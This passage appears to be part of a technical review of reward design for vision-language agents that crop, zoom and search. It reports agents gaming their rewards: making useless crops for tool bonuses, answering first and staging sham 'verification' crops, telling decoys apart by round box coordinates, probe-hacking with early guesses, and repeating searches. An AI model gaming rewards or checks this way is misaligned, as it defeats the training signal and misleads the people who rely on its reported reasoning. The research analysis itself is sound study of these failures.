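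The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, sees the question and the tool's output but not the agent's code or reasoning. Hou and colleagues tried judging the code and reasoning directly and found it expensive and unreliable. Hiding them also keeps the agent from raising its score by describing a bad crop well. The judge's prompt awards 1 for a clear view of at least one object in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Very large crops should score low because the target in them is hard to see. Clear misuse, such as using image files as a scratchpad, earns a negative score. On tasks that need no visual search, the tool score stays near zero except for penalties, so the agent has no reason to make needless calls.

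Suppose the answer score has a weight of 1, the tool score has a weight of 0.5, and a rollout without calls has a tool score of 0. A correct answer to the street-sign question then receives a reward of 1.5 after a crop of the sign, 1.125 after a crop of the sky and 1.0 after no crop. Because an irrelevant crop has a tool score of 0.25, the agent still gets more reward for making one than for making no crop. Scoring irrelevant crops at zero would remove this incentive.

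The score also applies to the whole rollout. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one crops the sign and answers correctly, one crops the sky and guesses correctly, and six crop the sky and answer wrongly. CodeV's training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so these three kinds of rollout get advantages of +1.08, +0.70 and −0.30, respectively. The useful crop now gets more credit than the useless one, but training still reinforces the useless one whenever the guess is right.

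Hou and colleagues compared four rewards by training the same fine-tuned model with each one. The last column shows the average score on six tests of mathematics, charts and exam questions.

| Reward | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 82.7 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 51.2 |
| Accuracy and consistency | 83.2 | 74.4 | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Accuracy and evidence, GPT-5-nano as judge | 84.3 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 52.4 |
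| Accuracy and evidence, Qwen as judge | 84.8 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 54.2 |

The evidence reward helps a little on visual search, where it beats the accuracy-only reward on V* by four questions. The larger gain in the last column is odd because few of those questions involve searching a photograph. Much of it comes from MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with diagrams, where the score was 27.3% with accuracy alone, 23.7% with one judge and 33.6% with the other. Swings that large suggest that variation between training runs accounts for some of the difference.

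The comparison measures accuracy but not faithfulness, which the reward is meant to improve. CodeV differs from DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner in its tools and its 333,000 fine-tuning examples, so its higher faithful rate can't be credited to the reward alone. The reward probably contributed, because the agent rewarded only for accuracy drifted towards reasoning in text. CodeV made slightly fewer tool calls per rollout as training went on, while its tool scores rose, so it wasn't increasing its reward by adding crops.

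### Credit for the crop alone

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) addresses lucky guesses after bad crops by giving the crop its own advantage. In the paper's initial error analysis on V*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88.0% of the questions correctly, and about 74% of its errors followed crops that missed the key evidence. Training with the DeepEyes reward raised accuracy to 90.1%, but bad crops still accounted for about 79% of the errors. On the 191 questions, the number of such errors fell from 17 to 15. The model was also much less certain when writing box coordinates than when writing ordinary reasoning, with an average entropy of 0.52 against 0.23. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

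The paper's method, Observation Policy Optimization, concentrates its rollouts where that uncertainty is high. It starts two rollouts per question and runs each up to its first crop. It then returns to the point just before the more uncertain crops and samples alternatives, rejecting any box that overlaps too much with one it already has. This normally yields eight rollouts, many of which share the same reasoning up to the crop.

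A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and one crop. It rates the evidence in the crop as insufficient, partial or sufficient, for a reward of −1, 0 or +1. Comparing these rewards among crops from the same starting point gives a local advantage, and the update uses

$$A_t=\begin{cases}\lambda\,A^{\text{local}} & \text{if token } t \text{ specifies the crop}\\ A^{\text{global}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

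where $A^{\text{global}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole rollout and $\lambda$ is a weight.

Suppose four rollouts begin with the same reasoning, that the street sign is too small to read. Two crop the sign, one crops the door with half the sign, and one crops the sky. Their local advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. If the agent guesses correctly after cropping the sky, training makes the guess more likely but the sky coordinates less likely. If it crops the sign and misreads it, training still makes the sign coordinates more likely. When all four crops are equally good or equally bad, their local advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from them about where to look.

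With the same data and base model, the method beat the DeepEyes reward on every test, though once by only 0.1 points:

| Base model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8 → 88.5 | 71.5 → 74.0 | 68.0 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82.7 → 85.9 | 71.5 → 78.4 | 71.1 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.1 → 92.7 | 82.4 → 85.5 | 77.8 → 80.8 |

An ablation on the smallest model kept the branching but applied the evidence score to the whole rollout, as CodeV does. This version scored 83.8% on V*, 76.5% at 4K and 73.8% at 8K. Giving the crop its own credit therefore added about two to three points on each test. The rest of the gain came from branching and evidence scores together, and the ablation can't show how much each contributed.

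Observation Policy Optimization improves the choice of crop but not the decision whether to crop. Its global reward is 0.8 for a correct direct answer and 2.0 for a correct answer after any crop with the zoom tool, so the agent has an even stronger reason than in DeepEyes to crop when it doesn't need to. The local advantage can't correct this because it only compares crops with other crops.

### Whether the agent used what it found

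A judge model can't determine from the crop alone whether the agent read it. Long and colleagues' judge model therefore checks whether the aim the agent states before a call matches one of the question's goals, and whether its next piece of reasoning after the call states the fact it was supposed to find. A matching aim earns 0.3 and a stated fact earns 0.7, while a call that serves no goal loses 0.3 and a repeated call loses 0.1. The resulting process reward is multiplied by 0.5 in training.

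In the street sign example, which has one goal, an agent earns 0.5 if it crops the sign and writes down the number, and 0.15 if it crops the sign but never mentions the number. With these weights, retrying a failed crop raises the expected reward if the retry has more than a one-in-seven chance of success.

The check after the call was essential. Long and colleagues trained an agent with process reward for its aims alone, without checking what it learned or penalizing repeats. Its process reward climbed to about 1.6 while its answer reward collapsed. The published formula can't produce a score that high, so this run must have rewarded the same aim repeatedly. The agent averaged 5.36 calls per question, more than three of them image searches, and its accuracy on search questions fell to 34.6%, against 59.4% with the full reward. In one rollout, it was asked when a video game would come out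 on the Nintendo Switch. The first search returned the date, but the agent ran eight more searches before giving it. Another run kept the check on learned facts but dropped the penalty for repeats, and its answer reward stayed stable.

The finished agent averaged 70.3% over seven tests, compared with 68.3% for SenseNova-MARS, an earlier agent with the same three tools, and made fewer tool calls. However, the finished agent was trained with only search tools, so the reward never scored a crop, and the agent's gains on visual tests are not evidence that rewarding crops helps.

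CodeV's judge checks the crop but not the reasoning, so it rewards a good crop that the agent ignores. In the formula of Long and colleagues, the check after a call compares the agent's text with the expected fact and doesn't involve the image. An agent that says it will zoom in on the sign, crops the sky and guesses the number could therefore pass both checks, unless the judge also inspects the crop, as the paper's appendix allows. The 97% agreement between this judge and human reviewers doesn't rule that out, because the reviewers checked answer scores and labels for finished agents, while the risk arises during training, when the agent can gain from the judge's mistakes.

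Text-search agents have the same problem, and Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, built a reward that tests whether the evidence matters to the agent. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results helped and cite the passages it relied on. One reward term checks that the citations are valid. Another alters the evidence and measures the change in the agent's verdict:

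$$R_{\text{change}}=\begin{cases}q-q' & \text{if the agent said the results helped}\\ q'-q & \text{if it said they did not}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the probability the agent assigns to "yes, this helped" given the real results, and $q'$ is that probability given altered ones. If the agent said yes, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, while an agent that says yes whatever the passages contain gets no reward. If the agent said no, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the probability should rise. A third term initially rewards answers that the cited passages support, then shifts towards rewarding correct answers as the agent improves.

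Ma and colleagues compared their agent with DeepResearcher, a search agent they retrained with the same tools but rewarded only for format and correctness. On HotpotQA and 2Wiki, two sets of questions that need several facts, their agent scored 67.2% and 78.0%, while DeepResearcher scored 61.7% and 67.4%. Their agent also did better on five datasets outside its training data. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher moved on after writing that it had found the information, while their agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

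This reward still doesn't test the answer. An agent could learn to notice swapped passages, cite the right ones and then answer from memory. The inserted passages are also a risk because they must look relevant but don't have to be true, so the agent earns reward for calling a plausible but made-up passage helpful.

### A reward without a judge

Altered evidence can also replace the judge. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, compare the agent's crop with a decoy crop from elsewhere in the image. They keep the text that the agent wrote after its own crop and compute how likely the model would have been to write the same text after the decoy. In simplified form the reward is

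$$r_{\text{crop}}=\log\frac{2p}{p+p'}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the text given the real crop and $p'$ its probability given the decoy. If the two are equal, the reward is 0. If the text is nine times as likely with the real crop, the reward is 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.69. If it is nine times as likely with the decoy, the reward is −1.61. In practice the method computes this token by token, limits the total to between −1 and 1, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it only when the answer is correct. It needs no target boxes, example rollouts or judge model.

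When Helm and Gurevych used only easy decoys, which didn't overlap the real crop, the agent learned to answer first and crop afterwards. Asked about the colour of a man's blue backpack, it guessed black from the full photograph, cropped 21% of the image to "verify" this and repeated its answer. They never saw this agent change its first guess after looking at a crop. A decoy from an unrelated part of the image makes almost any confident remark about the real crop look well supported, so the agent could raise its reward by repeating its first guess instead of choosing better crops.

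Harder decoys fixed this. In the final method, decoys don't overlap the real crop for the first 30% of training, and then the overlap rises steadily to an IoU of 0.175. The resulting agent cropped 0.8% of the same photograph and answered correctly. It averaged 75.4% over four benchmarks, against 72.0% with easy decoys only. The average is sensitive to the final overlap, dropping to 73.3% at 0.15 and 65.5% at 0.2.

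InternVL and Gemma found a different shortcut, learning to request boxes with round coordinates, such as (100, 100, 400, 400). The program's decoys had less regular numbers, so the model could tell the requested boxes from the decoys by their digits, without looking at the images. Helm and Gurevych prevented this by leaving the text of the call unchanged and swapping only the returned image.

They compared their reward with two earlier ones, then trained every agent further on VisualProbe questions, rewarding only accuracy. The scores are averages over V*, both versions of HR-Bench, and MME-RealWorld, a large set of questions on real photographs and documents.

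| Reward in the first stage | After the first stage | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, no tool available | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| Shrinking bonus from Pixel Reasoner | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| Gated bonus from DeepEyes | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Comparison with a decoy | 75.4 | 77.1 |

The decoy reward's advantage over a plain tool bonus is about one point, and it depends on the model. On InternVL, the decoy reward trailed the gated bonus by five points after the first training stage but led by 0.6 at the end. On Gemma, which went through only the first stage, it scored lowest of the three tool rewards.

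Helm and Gurevych also built a test in which the right crop is known exactly. Each image is a grid of photographs of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance, and the question asks which of the two is in a numbered cell. Across eight agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of the target that the crop covered, but only 0.53 with IoU. Covering the target matters more than cropping it tightly, which supports judging a crop by what it contains, as CodeV does.

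The same test complicates the case for evidence rewards. After the first stage, the agent trained with the gated bonus, which never inspects the crop, covered 90.4% of the target on average and answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.8% and 85.6% for the agent trained with the decoy comparison. In these grids the agent can rarely answer without seeing the right cell, so a correct answer is good evidence of a good crop. Checking the crop separately should matter most where the agent can often answer without it, but in those cases the crop may not be worth making.

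### Relevant crops that change little

Causal audits test whether an agent depends on its crops by altering them and checking whether its answer changes. Hou and colleagues ran such a test on V*, replacing every returned crop with a masked image, random noise, an unrelated region or nothing. CodeV's reasoning changed on 79% to 90% of the questions and its next action on 24% to 51%. But its final answer changed on only 8% to 10%, compared with about 5% for DeepEyes and 1% to 4% for Pixel Reasoner. They take this as a sign that CodeV relies on its tools, and its behaviour does respond to them more than that of the other two agents. Still, about nine in ten of its answers stayed the same without the evidence that its reward had trained it to collect. When a crop was useless, CodeV often reasoned from the full photograph instead and reached the same answer.

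Long and colleagues ran their finished agent on the same questions with and without its tools.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Answers the tools corrected | Answers the tools spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch (web search) | 171 | 14.6% | 63.7% | 86 | 2 |
| V* | 191 | 86.9% | 90.6% | 11 | 4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 500 | 79.4% | 81.2% | 44 | 35 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 500 | 75.8% | 78.4% | 62 | 49 |

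Searching the web supplies facts the model doesn't have and almost never does harm. Cropping mostly shows the agent something it could already see. At 4K, the agent made about 540 crops for a net gain of nine correct answers.

An unnecessary crop can also remove information. Helm and Gurevych included grids with a single cell, where the whole image is the target and zooming can't help. On the largest of these images, their final agent used the zoom tool for 99% of the questions, nearly always to enlarge the small number printed in the corner. Over all single-cell images, it scored 74.3% with the tool and 79.0% without it. When they added a small constant penalty for calls, the agent stopped using the tool altogether.

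## Rewarding only the calls that improve the answer

A crop can show the right sign and still be unnecessary, because the agent could already read it in the full photograph. This depends on the photograph and the model. A small model may need to enlarge a sign that a larger one can read without cropping, and it may stop needing to after some training. A designer therefore can't list the useful calls in advance, and a judge model that sees only the crop can't identify them either. The alternative is to base the reward on the difference between the agent's performance with and without the call. Unlike a tool bonus, this reward gives nothing for an unnecessary call, and unlike a call penalty, it doesn't penalize a useful one.

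An outcome reward also credits calls that don't improve the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents on four kinds of task and found that they made many of their calls on questions they could already solve without tools. It recommends crediting tools for the information they add. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, tested the calls of a newly fine-tuned model. Only 10% to 12% of the calls both raised the model's chance of answering correctly and did so because of what the crop showed. About two thirds of the credit under an outcome reward went to calls that met neither condition.

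Simpler measures used in place of a tool's benefit can mislead. One is question difficulty, but Mao and colleagues point out that a question the model keeps failing may be one that no tool can help with. Another is the benefit to a different model. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) scales its tool reward by how much tools help the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its agent scored 89.8% on V*, compared with 84.4% for the same base model trained to reason in text. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beacon* that labels from a larger model may not suit the model being trained.

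### Comparing answers before and after a call

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, measure the difference within a single rollout. Their agent crops, rotates and calculates by writing Python. Just before the first call, the training program interrupts the agent's reasoning, inserts the marker that opens an answer, and records what the model would answer at that point. It does the same after the last call and the reasoning that follows. These two interruptions are called probes. A rule-based checker scores each answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is unreadable, and the value of the call is

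$$\Delta=r(a_{\text{after}})-r(a_{\text{before}})$$

Feng and colleagues normalise $\Delta$ within the group to get a second advantage, which they give a weight of 0.15 alongside the ordinary outcome advantage. They also use $\Delta$ to decide which parts of the rollout receive the outcome advantage.

Suppose the number on the street sign is 27 and all eight rollouts crop. Two crops correct a wrong answer, two leave a right answer unchanged, three leave the agent still wrong, and one turns a right answer wrong. Half the final answers are right, so the outcome advantages are +1 and −1. The combined advantages are:

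| Effect of the crop | Answer before → after | $\Delta$ | Reasoning before the call | The call and later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the answer | 21 → 27 | +2 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Changes nothing, right | 27 → 27 | 0 | +0.97 | −0.03 |
| Changes nothing, wrong | 21 → 21 | 0 | −1.03 | −0.03 |
| Spoils the answer | 27 → 21 | −2 | 0 | −1.00 |

Ordinary GRPO would give +1 to the redundant crop and −1 to the sound reasoning that came before the harmful one. TACO avoids both mistakes. (The pseudocode in the appendix differs from the main text here and always applies the outcome advantage to the text after the call.)

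A redundant crop loses its credit but receives almost no penalty, so training has little effect on an existing habit of cropping. If all eight rollouts are right and half of them zoom in on the sky, every advantage is zero. This is still better than the DeepEyes bonus, which would reinforce those crops. The routing is also imperfect, because an agent usually writes that it needs to zoom in before it writes the code. Training reinforces that plan when the crop was redundant and discourages it when a sensible crop failed.

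The agent trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.6% on V*, 83.8% on HR-Bench 4K and 81.6% on HR-Bench 8K. It averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for PyVision-RL, the best earlier agent in the comparison. The same method raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 72.9% to 78.8% over five benchmarks. Without the routing, the Qwen2.5-VL-7B agent's average on those five fell from 72.0% to 70.0%. Feng and colleagues give no final scores for a model trained on the same data with an outcome reward alone, so it is unclear how much the whole method contributed.

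They don't report call rates either. They infer selective tool use from response length, which fell by about a tenth during training, and from speed. The agent took 2.3 seconds per V* question, compared with 2.8 to 3.6 for earlier agents.

### Probe-hacking

Interrupting the agent allows a shortcut that Feng and colleagues call probe-hacking. If the agent writes its best guess early in its reasoning, the probe copies it. If the reward were the sum of the two probe scores, an early correct guess that stayed unchanged to the end would earn +2. A crop that corrected a wrong answer would earn −1 + 1 = 0, the same as a crop that made a correct answer wrong.

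Subtracting one score from the other removes the gain from guessing early, because the guess appears in both answers and raises both scores equally, so $\Delta$ stays at zero. Early answers are common even in agents trained without probes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before its first crop on 88% of V* questions, and that its final answer was the same in 95% of those cases.

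When Feng and colleagues trained with the sum, the five-benchmark average fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. Training accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off below that of ordinary GRPO, which they interpret as probe-hacking. The training curve shows the reward for final answers, though, and a copied guess doesn't raise that reward by itself. They also didn't count how often the agent answered early, so the experiment shows that the sum is a worse reward but doesn't establish that probe-hacking is the reason.

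Subtraction also creates an incentive to start with a wrong answer. An agent that can already read 27 might write that the number looks like 21, crop the sign and then correct itself, which would give a $\Delta$ of +2. In the example group, its early reasoning would then receive +1.22, compared with +0.97 if it had been right from the start. Feng and colleagues report no test for this behaviour.

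Feng and colleagues defend the subtraction with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem on reward shaping. Under the theorem, a designer can add the change in some measure of progress to the reward at every step without changing which behaviour is best, because the changes cancel over the whole rollout. TACO adds only the change across the tool call. It leaves out the change over the earlier step, where an agent that talked itself into a wrong answer would lose as much reward as it later regained. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee anything for their method.

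### Whether the crop made the difference

A before-and-after comparison credits the tool call with everything that follows it, including extra reasoning that might have corrected the answer anyway. The first probe may also underestimate the agent, because the agent has to answer just when it has decided to look more closely.

Peng and colleagues add a second comparison to separate the image from the extra reasoning. At each call they compute $U$, the probability the model gives to the correct option relative to the other options, in three situations: answering at once, answering after the real crop, and answering after random patches of the same size. The credit for the call is

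$$q=\min\big(U_{\text{crop}}-U_{\text{now}},\;U_{\text{crop}}-U_{\text{random}}\big)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.30 when the model answers at once, 0.90 after the crop and 0.35 after random patches, the differences are 0.60 and 0.55, and the credit is the smaller, 0.55. If random patches also raise the probability to 0.85, the credit is only 0.05, because almost any image would have helped about as much. In a correct rollout, a call whose credit exceeds a small threshold gets a bonus. All other calls get a penalty of 0.05. With at most six calls per rollout, these penalties can't make a correct answer score below a wrong one.

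Peng and colleagues started from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it with several rewards, including one modelled on TACO. The average covers seven benchmarks, and the last two columns refer to V*.

| Reward | Average | V* | Calls per question | Calls failing either comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.9 | 80.1 | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Before and after, as in TACO | 71.6 | 85.1 | 2.45 | 62.9% |
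| Crop against random patches only | 69.4 | 82.2 | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Crop against answering at once only | 71.3 | 84.3 | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Both comparisons | 76.1 | 89.5 | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The TACO-style reward improved accuracy, but the agent made more calls than it did with the outcome reward. This casts doubt on inferring selective tool use from speed. The agent scored only 76.2% on HR-Bench 4K and 72.0% on HR-Bench 8K, well below Feng and colleagues' results, though their data and fine-tuning may explain much of the gap.

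Using both comparisons worked best, but the outcome-only run is a weak baseline. Mini-o3, which Lai and colleagues also trained with an outcome reward, scored 87.4% on V* in the same evaluation. The table's last column also favours the final method, because it applies the standard the method was trained to meet. In a less circular check, each agent had to answer right after its first crop. For the agent trained with both comparisons, the real crop raised V* accuracy by 6.8 points over answering without a crop and by 11.0 over a random patch. For the outcome-only agent, neither gain exceeded two points.

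Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a small penalty for tool calls count as much as a large one, just as it does with tool bonuses. Peng and colleagues therefore normalise only the outcome reward and leave the call penalty in its original units. When they normalised the total reward instead, the agent made 0.78 calls per question and its average across seven benchmarks fell to 64.5%. That run also lacked a lower limit on the standard deviation, so the normalisation may not explain the whole drop.

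Calls that help only in combination are harder to credit. Suppose the agent first crops the row of shops to find the blue door, then crops the sign above it. If the first crop doesn't make the number readable, Peng and colleagues' method penalizes it by 0.05 and gives all the credit to the second. TACO credits the whole sequence, but a pointless third crop would share that credit. Feng and colleagues say that almost all their rollouts had a single call, so their results hardly test this case. In practice, the penalty on a useful first step may do little harm, since the reward for a correct answer is 1.

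### Knowing when to call and gaining from the call

Wang, Shi and colleagues distinguish mode adaptiveness, which is calling tools on the questions that need them, from tool effect, which is how much the calls help or harm the answers. To measure both, they first gave each agent five attempts at every question under a prompt that forbade tools. A question counted as easy for that agent if at least four attempts were correct and as hard if at most one was. They then allowed tools and sampled five more attempts. Gain is the share of all attempts that used a tool and solved a hard question, and harm is the share that used a tool and failed an easy one.

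The table averages five benchmarks of perception and reasoning. Metis is an earlier agent trained to make fewer calls.

| Agent | Answers easy questions directly | Uses tools on hard questions | Gain | Harm | Change in accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 93.0% | 4.3% | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 0.6% | 99.7% | 7.9 | 6.1 | +0.8 |
| CodeV | 77.5% | 14.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
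| Metis | 72.7% | 32.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Beacon | 22.9% | 94.8% | 9.3 | 6.2 | +2.0 |

An agent that always or never calls tools averages 50% over the first two measures, and the earlier agents average between 46% and 53%. Their tool use is mostly a fixed habit, and the harm from tool calls offsets most or all of the gain. DeepEyesV2's small rise in accuracy comes entirely from BabyVision, a visual perception benchmark on which the prompt forbidding tools cut its score to 1.4%. On the other four benchmarks, tools lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points on average.

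Chance inflates both the gains and the harms. Suppose a tool does nothing and the model gets a question right 40% of the time. The model has a 34% chance of succeeding at most once in five attempts, which would label the question "hard". If the model then uses the tool on every attempt, 40% of those attempts will count as gains. Chance can produce apparent harms in the same way, so the difference between gains and harms is more informative than either alone.

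Beacon's reward compares the eight rollouts on a question, much like CodeVision's bonus for optional tools. A correct direct answer always earns 1. A correct answer that used code earns 1 if no direct answer in the group was correct, and 0.25 otherwise. Wrong answers earn 0. The total reward gives this score a weight of 0.9 and correct format a weight of 0.1.

One lucky guess can reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose four rollouts crop the street sign and three of them are right, while another four answer directly and one is right. The correct direct answer gets an advantage of +2.46, each correct crop +0.10 and each wrong answer −0.69. The average advantage is −0.10 for cropping and +0.10 for answering directly, so training favours answering directly even though cropping succeeded three times as often. If the correct direct answer had been wrong, the averages would have been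 +0.77 for cropping and −0.77 for answering directly. With four answer options, at least one of four blind guesses is right 68% of the time.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found a stronger version of this problem in one variant. For every question, they generated an additional group of rollouts without tools, and they treated the question as solvable without tools if any direct answer in either group was correct. Code use collapsed, and accuracy fell sharply on V* and HR-Bench. They explain that one correct answer among many attempts is a poor guide to whether a single attempt will succeed. The final reward uses fewer direct attempts but still relies on the best of them. Comparing success rates with and without tools would avoid much of the problem.

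The method also learns from questions that all eight rollouts fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a hint that doesn't contain the answer, and the model tries again with the hint. Training then treats the new rollouts as if the model had never seen the hint. About 40% of the failed groups became useful for training this way.

The base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 52.9% over thirteen benchmarks. Fine-tuning by imitation raised this to 56.9%, ordinary GRPO to 57.1%, the new reward to 57.8% and the new reward with hints to 59.0%. Imitation therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. The average of the two adaptiveness measures was 56.3% with ordinary GRPO, 59.7% with the new reward and 58.8% after adding the hints.

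The finished agent scored 89.0% on V*, 84.3% on HR-Bench 4K and 81.9% on HR-Bench 8K. It used tools in 71% of its attempts on HR-Bench 4K and 95% of those on BabyVision. Even on easy questions, it used them 77% of the time. So its main advantage over the earlier agents is that its calls help more, and it still needs to get much better at deciding when to call.

### Choosing questions that still need a crop

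If an agent is bad at cropping, its crops bring little benefit even on questions that require cropping. A reward based on measured benefit can then discourage the practice the agent needs, as the outcome reward did in *Pixel Reasoner*. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares tool-using and direct rollouts on the same question, but also sets a floor on the credit for tool calls. If the advantages on the calls' tokens average below zero, it raises them all equally until the average is zero. For example, advantages of −1.2, −0.6 and +0.6 become −0.8, −0.2 and +1.0. The floor keeps the reward from discouraging practice, but it also raises the average for calls that deserve a negative one.

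Zhao, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much a correct crop helps, instead of how much the agent's own crop helps. They repeatedly filter the questions, keeping only those where being given a correct crop helps the current model, but the agent still has to find the region itself during training. This filtering requires a known target region for every question, so they generated 13,000 questions about objects that an image segmentation model had located. Each object fits in a box of 64 by 64 pixels.

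The selection can fail if the model has forgotten how to answer directly, because it then underestimates what the model can see in the whole image. To prevent this, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues add an adaptiveness reward. With $a$ as the share of the twelve rollouts that are correct, and $d$ as the share that are both correct and tool-free,

$$r_{\text{adapt}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a correct direct answer, if } a\ge 0.5 \text{ and } d\ge 0.25\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

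The bonus therefore applies only if at least six of the twelve rollouts are correct, including at least three that don't use a tool. It has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Suppose six of eight cropping rollouts and three of four direct ones are correct. Leaving aside the format term, a correct direct rollout earns 1.1 and a correct cropping rollout earns 0.9, which gives advantages of +0.88 and +0.41. If only two direct rollouts were correct, none would receive the bonus.

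The thresholds don't guarantee that direct answers are reliable. A group with nine direct attempts, three of them successful, and three successful crops also meets both conditions, even though two thirds of the direct attempts failed. The mistake does little damage because the bonus is small and cropping still earns more on average in that group. In Beacon, by contrast, a lucky direct answer cuts the reward for every correct crop by three quarters.

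Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed the selection and the adaptiveness reward in turn, starting from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ZoomBench is another test of small details.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench | Rollouts with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.1 | 77.3 | 56.8 | 88.8% at the end |
| No selection | 86.4 | 71.5 | 48.2 | below 1% by step 24 |
| No adaptiveness reward | 90.1 | 74.8 | 56.3 | 99.4% at the end |
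| Neither | 90.1 | 71.9 | 55.5 | 98.3% at the end |
| No tools in training or testing | 86.9 | 70.6 | 51.0 | none |

The adaptiveness reward caused tool use to collapse when the training questions didn't need tools. If all twelve rollouts on such a question are correct and three of them answer without cropping, those three get an advantage of +1.73 and the other nine get −0.58. Selection removes most of these questions. Using the reward and selection together gave the best result on HR-Bench 8K, but on V* it did no better than using neither.

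Cropping helps the trained agent on large photographs, and its HR-Bench 8K score falls to 71.5% without crops. The method also worked with two newer four-billion-parameter base models. Trained this way, Qwen3-VL-4B reached 94.6% on V* and 80.8% on HR-Bench 8K, and Qwen3.5-4B reached 95.1% and 84.5%.

It isn't clear how much the repeated measurement contributes, because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report no run that selected the questions only once, before training. The share of candidates that passed stayed between 18% and 28% over the 40 training steps, so the need for a crop may have changed little on questions about such small objects. Mao and colleagues fixed their labels before reinforcement learning and still got a large gain over a uniform bonus. Repeated measurement probably matters more for training sets like the one in DeepEyes, where the model learned to answer many more questions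 without its tools.

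## Keeping the reward simple and encouraging exploration

Most of the reward terms designers have added to stop shortcuts have created new ones. A bonus for code led to placeholder comments, a reward for finding the upright view led an agent to name the original image, and a comparison with decoy crops led two models to request boxes with round coordinates. The simplest response is to reward only success, so that a tool call earns nothing in itself. Supporters of this approach add that the designer's goal is correct answers, not a particular rate of tool use.

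Agents trained with an outcome reward often stop calling tools. Researchers who keep the reward simple therefore change other parts of training, such as the example rollouts, the treatment of unfinished attempts, and the range of things the agent tries.

### Rewarding only completed tasks

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defends the plain reward for text agents. Another language model plays the customers of a simulated shop and airline, and the agent serves them by looking up or changing records with database tools. The agent earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise, with no credit for correct format, the right tool name or a call that runs without errors.

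One argument for a simple reward is that rewarding particular tool calls may discourage trial and error, because an agent can often reach the right result by several routes. Another is that an agent can't exploit format or call syntax if neither earns a reward. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with such a reward scored 67.3% on the retail part of the TAU2 benchmark, compared with 58.2% after imitation alone. On telecom tasks, which differ from the training data, imitation lowered the score from 24.8% to 19.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.3%.

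Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained no agent with a shaped reward, so their results show that a plain reward can work, but not that it works better than a shaped one. Some of the original tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a fact, such as how many items are in stock, but they dropped this requirement during training because it made correct tool use harder to learn. An agent that updates the database correctly but never answers the customer's question can therefore earn full reward.

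Hong and colleagues also settled on a simple reward for vision agents. After their bonus for code failed, they fine-tuned the model on example rollouts and then rewarded only accuracy and format. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 78.5% to 81.8% on V* and from 56.8% to 63.7% on the web-search benchmark MMSearch. The agent made fewer tool calls as training went on, but the number still varied widely between questions, which they interpret as a sign that the agent learned when it needs a tool. The measurements in *Beacon* cast doubt on this interpretation, since the finished agent used tools on almost all the questions it could reliably solve without them.

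### Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update

A plain reward still penalises rollouts that run out of turns, unless the designer leaves them out of the update, as in Mini-o3. Lai and colleagues do so because nobody knows whether such a rollout would have ended correctly, and because penalising it teaches the agent to answer early. They multiply each advantage by a mask:

$$A_i'=M_i A_i$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the rollout finished within the limits on turns and text length, and 0 if it didn't. The update then averages over the finished rollouts only.

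Suppose that two of eight rollouts on the street-sign question are correct, four are wrong and two run out of turns. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58. With the mask, the two unfinished rollouts get an advantage of 0. Their zero rewards still count in the group mean, so the six finished rollouts have an average advantage of +0.19, which leaves a slight preference for finishing.

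The mask raised accuracy on the hard part of VisualProbe from 32.2% to 44.4% and the average length of a correct rollout from 3.0 to 5.5 turns. About 14% of the agent's correct answers on the hard questions took eight or more turns with the mask, compared with 1% without it. All rollouts in training were shorter than eight turns.

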